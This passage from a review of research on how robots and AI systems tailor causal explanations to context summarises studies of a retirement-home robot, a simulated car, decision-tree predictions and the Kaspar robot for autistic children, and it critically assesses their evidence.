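In the kitchen, the explanation should be that the dishwasher is closed and the robot is going there to open it. But as printed, the formula for step 2 leaves out the conditions of the current plan. Opening the dishwasher is a small plan within the larger plan of storing a cup. If the closed door is a condition of the small plan, as seems natural, the explanation will omit that the dishwasher is closed, which is the one fact the user needs. The accompanying text includes the current plan, so the formula probably contains an error.

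The list of expected actions can differ between users. Someone who ordered the cleaning expects the robot to come into the kitchen, while a housemate may not. The list is a rough substitute for K, but it records only the order of actions, not the reasons for them. So once the robot has explained to a user why it went to the dishwasher, it will not explain the same sequence to that user again, even if it later has a different reason. Wang and colleagues ran the algorithms in a simulated household but did not ask users to judge the results.

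### A relative, a resident and a technician

In SmartEx, a person's role affects which facts they hear, but researchers at the universities of Málaga and Umeå use the role mainly to choose the wording. *Personalized causal explanations of a robot’s behavior* (2025) describes their retirement-home robot, which logs each event with the conditions in its program that led to it. When someone asks a question, a classifier uses the question's wording to identify the event they mean and whether they are a resident, a relative or a technician. The system retrieves the event's direct causes from the log, and a language model rewrites them for that role.

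Thirty people, mostly staff from an electronics department, judged the answers. They considered four events, with a question from each of the three roles, and chose the best of four versions each time. All the versions drew on the same logged causes, but the language model received different additional information:

| Information added to the causes | Share of the 360 choices |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
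| The question | 6% |
| The role | 16% |
| The question and the role | 72% |

The paper's conclusion describes the last figure as the share of participants who preferred the combined version, but it is an average over the 12 cases.

The combined version's advantage comes partly from addressing the right person. When a relative asked why her father Alberto had chosen from the menu, the version based on the role alone said good morning to Alberto instead of to her. Participants chose the combined version 87.5% of the time for relatives' questions, compared with 62.5% for residents' and 66% for technicians'.

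Some of the differences in preference are too large to be explained by the role. In one example, a relative asks why the robot detected her father, Jose. The explanation based only on her question gives the same three causes, in almost the same words, as the one based on both her question and her role, yet nobody chose the first and 80% chose the second. Participants had to pick a single favourite, so even a slight preference could produce a large gap.

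Their choices also do not show that an answer was accurate. For a relative who asked why the robot was moving around her father's room, 26 of the 30 participants chose an answer suggesting that the robot might remind him about his medication. The log recorded only that the robot had finished a request and was looking for something to do. The language model had invented the medication, although the log was meant to keep the answers factually correct.

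In a further test, participants made up 90 questions while imagining themselves in the three roles, and the classifier identified the role correctly for 76 of them. This may be accurate enough for choosing a tone, but not for protecting privacy, because anyone can ask about "my father". The researchers suggest identity cards or badges for that. They also acknowledge that people who really have these roles should judge the answers.

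### A car changes lanes

An earlier experiment found that some differences between people hardly matter. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2023) showed 189 people three clips of a simulated car on a motorway. After each clip, participants ranked seven explanations of what the car had just done. Four came from a program that uses a version of Halpern and Pearl's definition of cause to find what would have changed the car's decision. The other three came from older methods based on rules of thumb.

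Participants preferred the causal explanations to older ones that used the same kind of information. One older method produced the explanation that the car had moved right because it was in the left lane. The causal explanation also included the facts that a collision in the left lane was about two seconds away and that the right lane was empty.

The kind of information in an explanation also mattered. An older method that described the traffic ranked above the causal explanations that cited the car's rewards or the probabilities of different outcomes. So citing a genuine cause was not enough when that cause was a number inside the planning program.

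In their longer version (2022), Nashed and colleagues report the same preferences across genders, age groups, levels of technology use and amounts of driving. This counts against using such traits to choose an explanation, including the technical level that SmartEx relies on. Knowledge could still matter, because all the participants had watched the same clip, and frequent driving does not teach people how this car chooses its actions.

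### An unexpected childcare place

People's expectations made more difference. In *Influence of Context on Users’ Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) asked 83 people to imagine running a childcare centre or working in sales for a telephone company. A program predicted which children would get a place or which customers would leave. Participants guessed each outcome, saw the prediction, and then compared two explanations of it.

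The basic explanation listed the facts that led to the prediction. The longer one also addressed what someone might have expected from the overall statistics. For example, children who already have good childcare usually go on the waiting list, and only 11% get priority. But the program gave one such child priority because the parents' employment was challenging and the child's health was average, and nearly all children with good childcare in those circumstances get priority.

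Participants rated how well each explanation helped them understand the program's reasoning and how willing it made them to act on the prediction. These are the averages out of 5:

| Case | Understanding: basic | Understanding: longer | Willingness to act: basic | Willingness to act: longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare, guess matched | 3.20 | 3.61 | 3.41 | 3.64 |
| Childcare, guess differed | 2.66 | 3.61 | 2.87 | 3.40 |
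| Telephone company, guess matched | 3.35 | 3.45 | 3.17 | 3.14 |
| Telephone company, guess differed | 3.25 | 3.62 | 2.83 | 3.25 |

The longer explanation helped most when the prediction contradicted the participant's guess. When the guess was right, participants in the childcare experiment found more irrelevant, misleading or contradictory material in the longer version. In the telephone company experiment, the differences in understanding were not statistically significant, and willingness to act rose only when the guess was wrong.

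This supports the idea that an explanation should address the foil, but the program took the expectation from statistics, without access to each participant's guess. The longer explanations had about twice as many words as the others, which may also have contributed. The ratings of understanding are opinions, and nobody had to predict what the program would do in a new case after reading the explanations.

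A second experiment, with 89 people, varied the goal. Participants imagined being patients whose risk of heart disease a program had classified as high or low. Their goal was to understand the prediction, change it, or keep it the same. After a basic explanation, they chose at least three follow-up questions from a list of six.

The question "Which changes would give me a different prediction?" ranked first for people who wanted to understand or change the prediction, and second for those who wanted to keep it. For people who wanted a change, its answer scored 6.27 out of 7 for usefulness, against 5.12 for the basic explanation. For the other two goals, usefulness did not differ significantly between the explanations. Goals therefore affected what people asked more consistently than how useful they found the answers. Each goal belonged to a different imaginary patient, so some of the differences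 may come from the patients' medical details.

### Kaspar cannot see the lion

The best evidence that causal explanations change what people do comes from Kaspar, a humanoid robot that helps autistic children practise seeing things from another person's viewpoint. In one game, Kaspar asks for a picture of an animal, such as a lion, and the child holds one up. An adult then asks whether Kaspar can see the lion. If the child answers wrongly, Kaspar might explain, "I cannot see the animal, because you are holding it too high."

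Araujo, Holthaus and colleagues, in *Kaspar Causally Explains*, compute these explanations with Halpern and Pearl's definition of cause. If we write each variable as 1 when nothing is wrong and 0 otherwise, their model has two equations:

- CanSee = min(Awake, EyesUncovered, ViewClear)
- SeesLion = min(CanSee, RightAnimal, Position, Rotation, Height, Distance)

Suppose Kaspar is asleep and the picture is too far away. Each fact is a cause of Kaspar not seeing the lion, because SeesLion depends on either variable if we set the other to 1. The case resembles the burst pipe and the river, where each was enough to flood the cellar. To avoid overwhelming the child, Kaspar mentions only one cause, chosen using a ranking made by experts. The child's wrong answer is evidence about K, but Kaspar cannot tell from it which cause the child has overlooked.

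Araujo and colleagues showed 16 videos of Kaspar's explanations to 20 adults, all doctoral students or university staff. The participants rated the explanations above the neutral midpoint for every video and on all eight questions, which covered qualities such as completeness, usefulness and trustworthiness. The study did not compare these explanations with any others. The adults could also easily understand why a blindfolded robot cannot see a lion, so their ratings are a poor guide to what autistic children need.

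The children's results came later, in *Kaspar Explains* (Holthaus, Lakatos and colleagues, 2026), which alternated phases with and without causal explanations for ten autistic children at a special needs school. The children performed significantly more correct actions with explanations (p = 0.04). An earlier paper, also called *Kaspar Explains*, reports that explanations helped ten children improve faster over three sessions, and may describe the same experiment.

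The Kaspar study measures behaviour, but the sample is small and the comparison was with no explanation. It therefore supports giving children causes and doesn't show whether fitting them to the individual child helps. The explanations also work as instructions. A child who hears that the picture is too high can lower it without thinking about what Kaspar sees. Testing the child with an obstacle that Kaspar has never explained could show whether the child understands or is only following instructions.

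### Which factors have support

| Contextual factor | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise or a wrong expectation | People want explanations more (Wang and colleagues) and value one that addresses the expectation (Maruf and colleagues) | Both studies rely on imagined situations and people's own ratings |
| Goal | It affects which questions people ask and which answers they find useful (Maruf and colleagues) | Each goal came with a different patient |
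| Time pressure | People prefer causal to counterfactual explanations (Trapp and colleagues) | 17 participants and no significance tests |
| Role | People prefer answers worded for the role (*Personalized causal explanations of a robot’s behavior*) | The judges only imagined having the roles |
| Age, gender and technology use | No difference in preferences (Nashed and colleagues) | Everyone had seen the same events |

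None of these experiments tests SmartEx's rules that busy people should get less detail, that guests should be told less than co-workers, or that answers should get shorter after the second request. Those rules, like the experts' ranking of Kaspar's causes, still rest on the designers' judgement. For guests, a preference test would not be enough, because the owner may want to keep private what a guest would like to hear.

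Sadeghi and colleagues made the most direct comparison of adapted and fixed explanations in an experiment with 159 people, using a simulated home. The simulator records how people use the devices, how long they take to finish a task and how they rate each explanation, so researchers can check whether the explanation people like best is also the one that helps them with a task such as turning off the heater.
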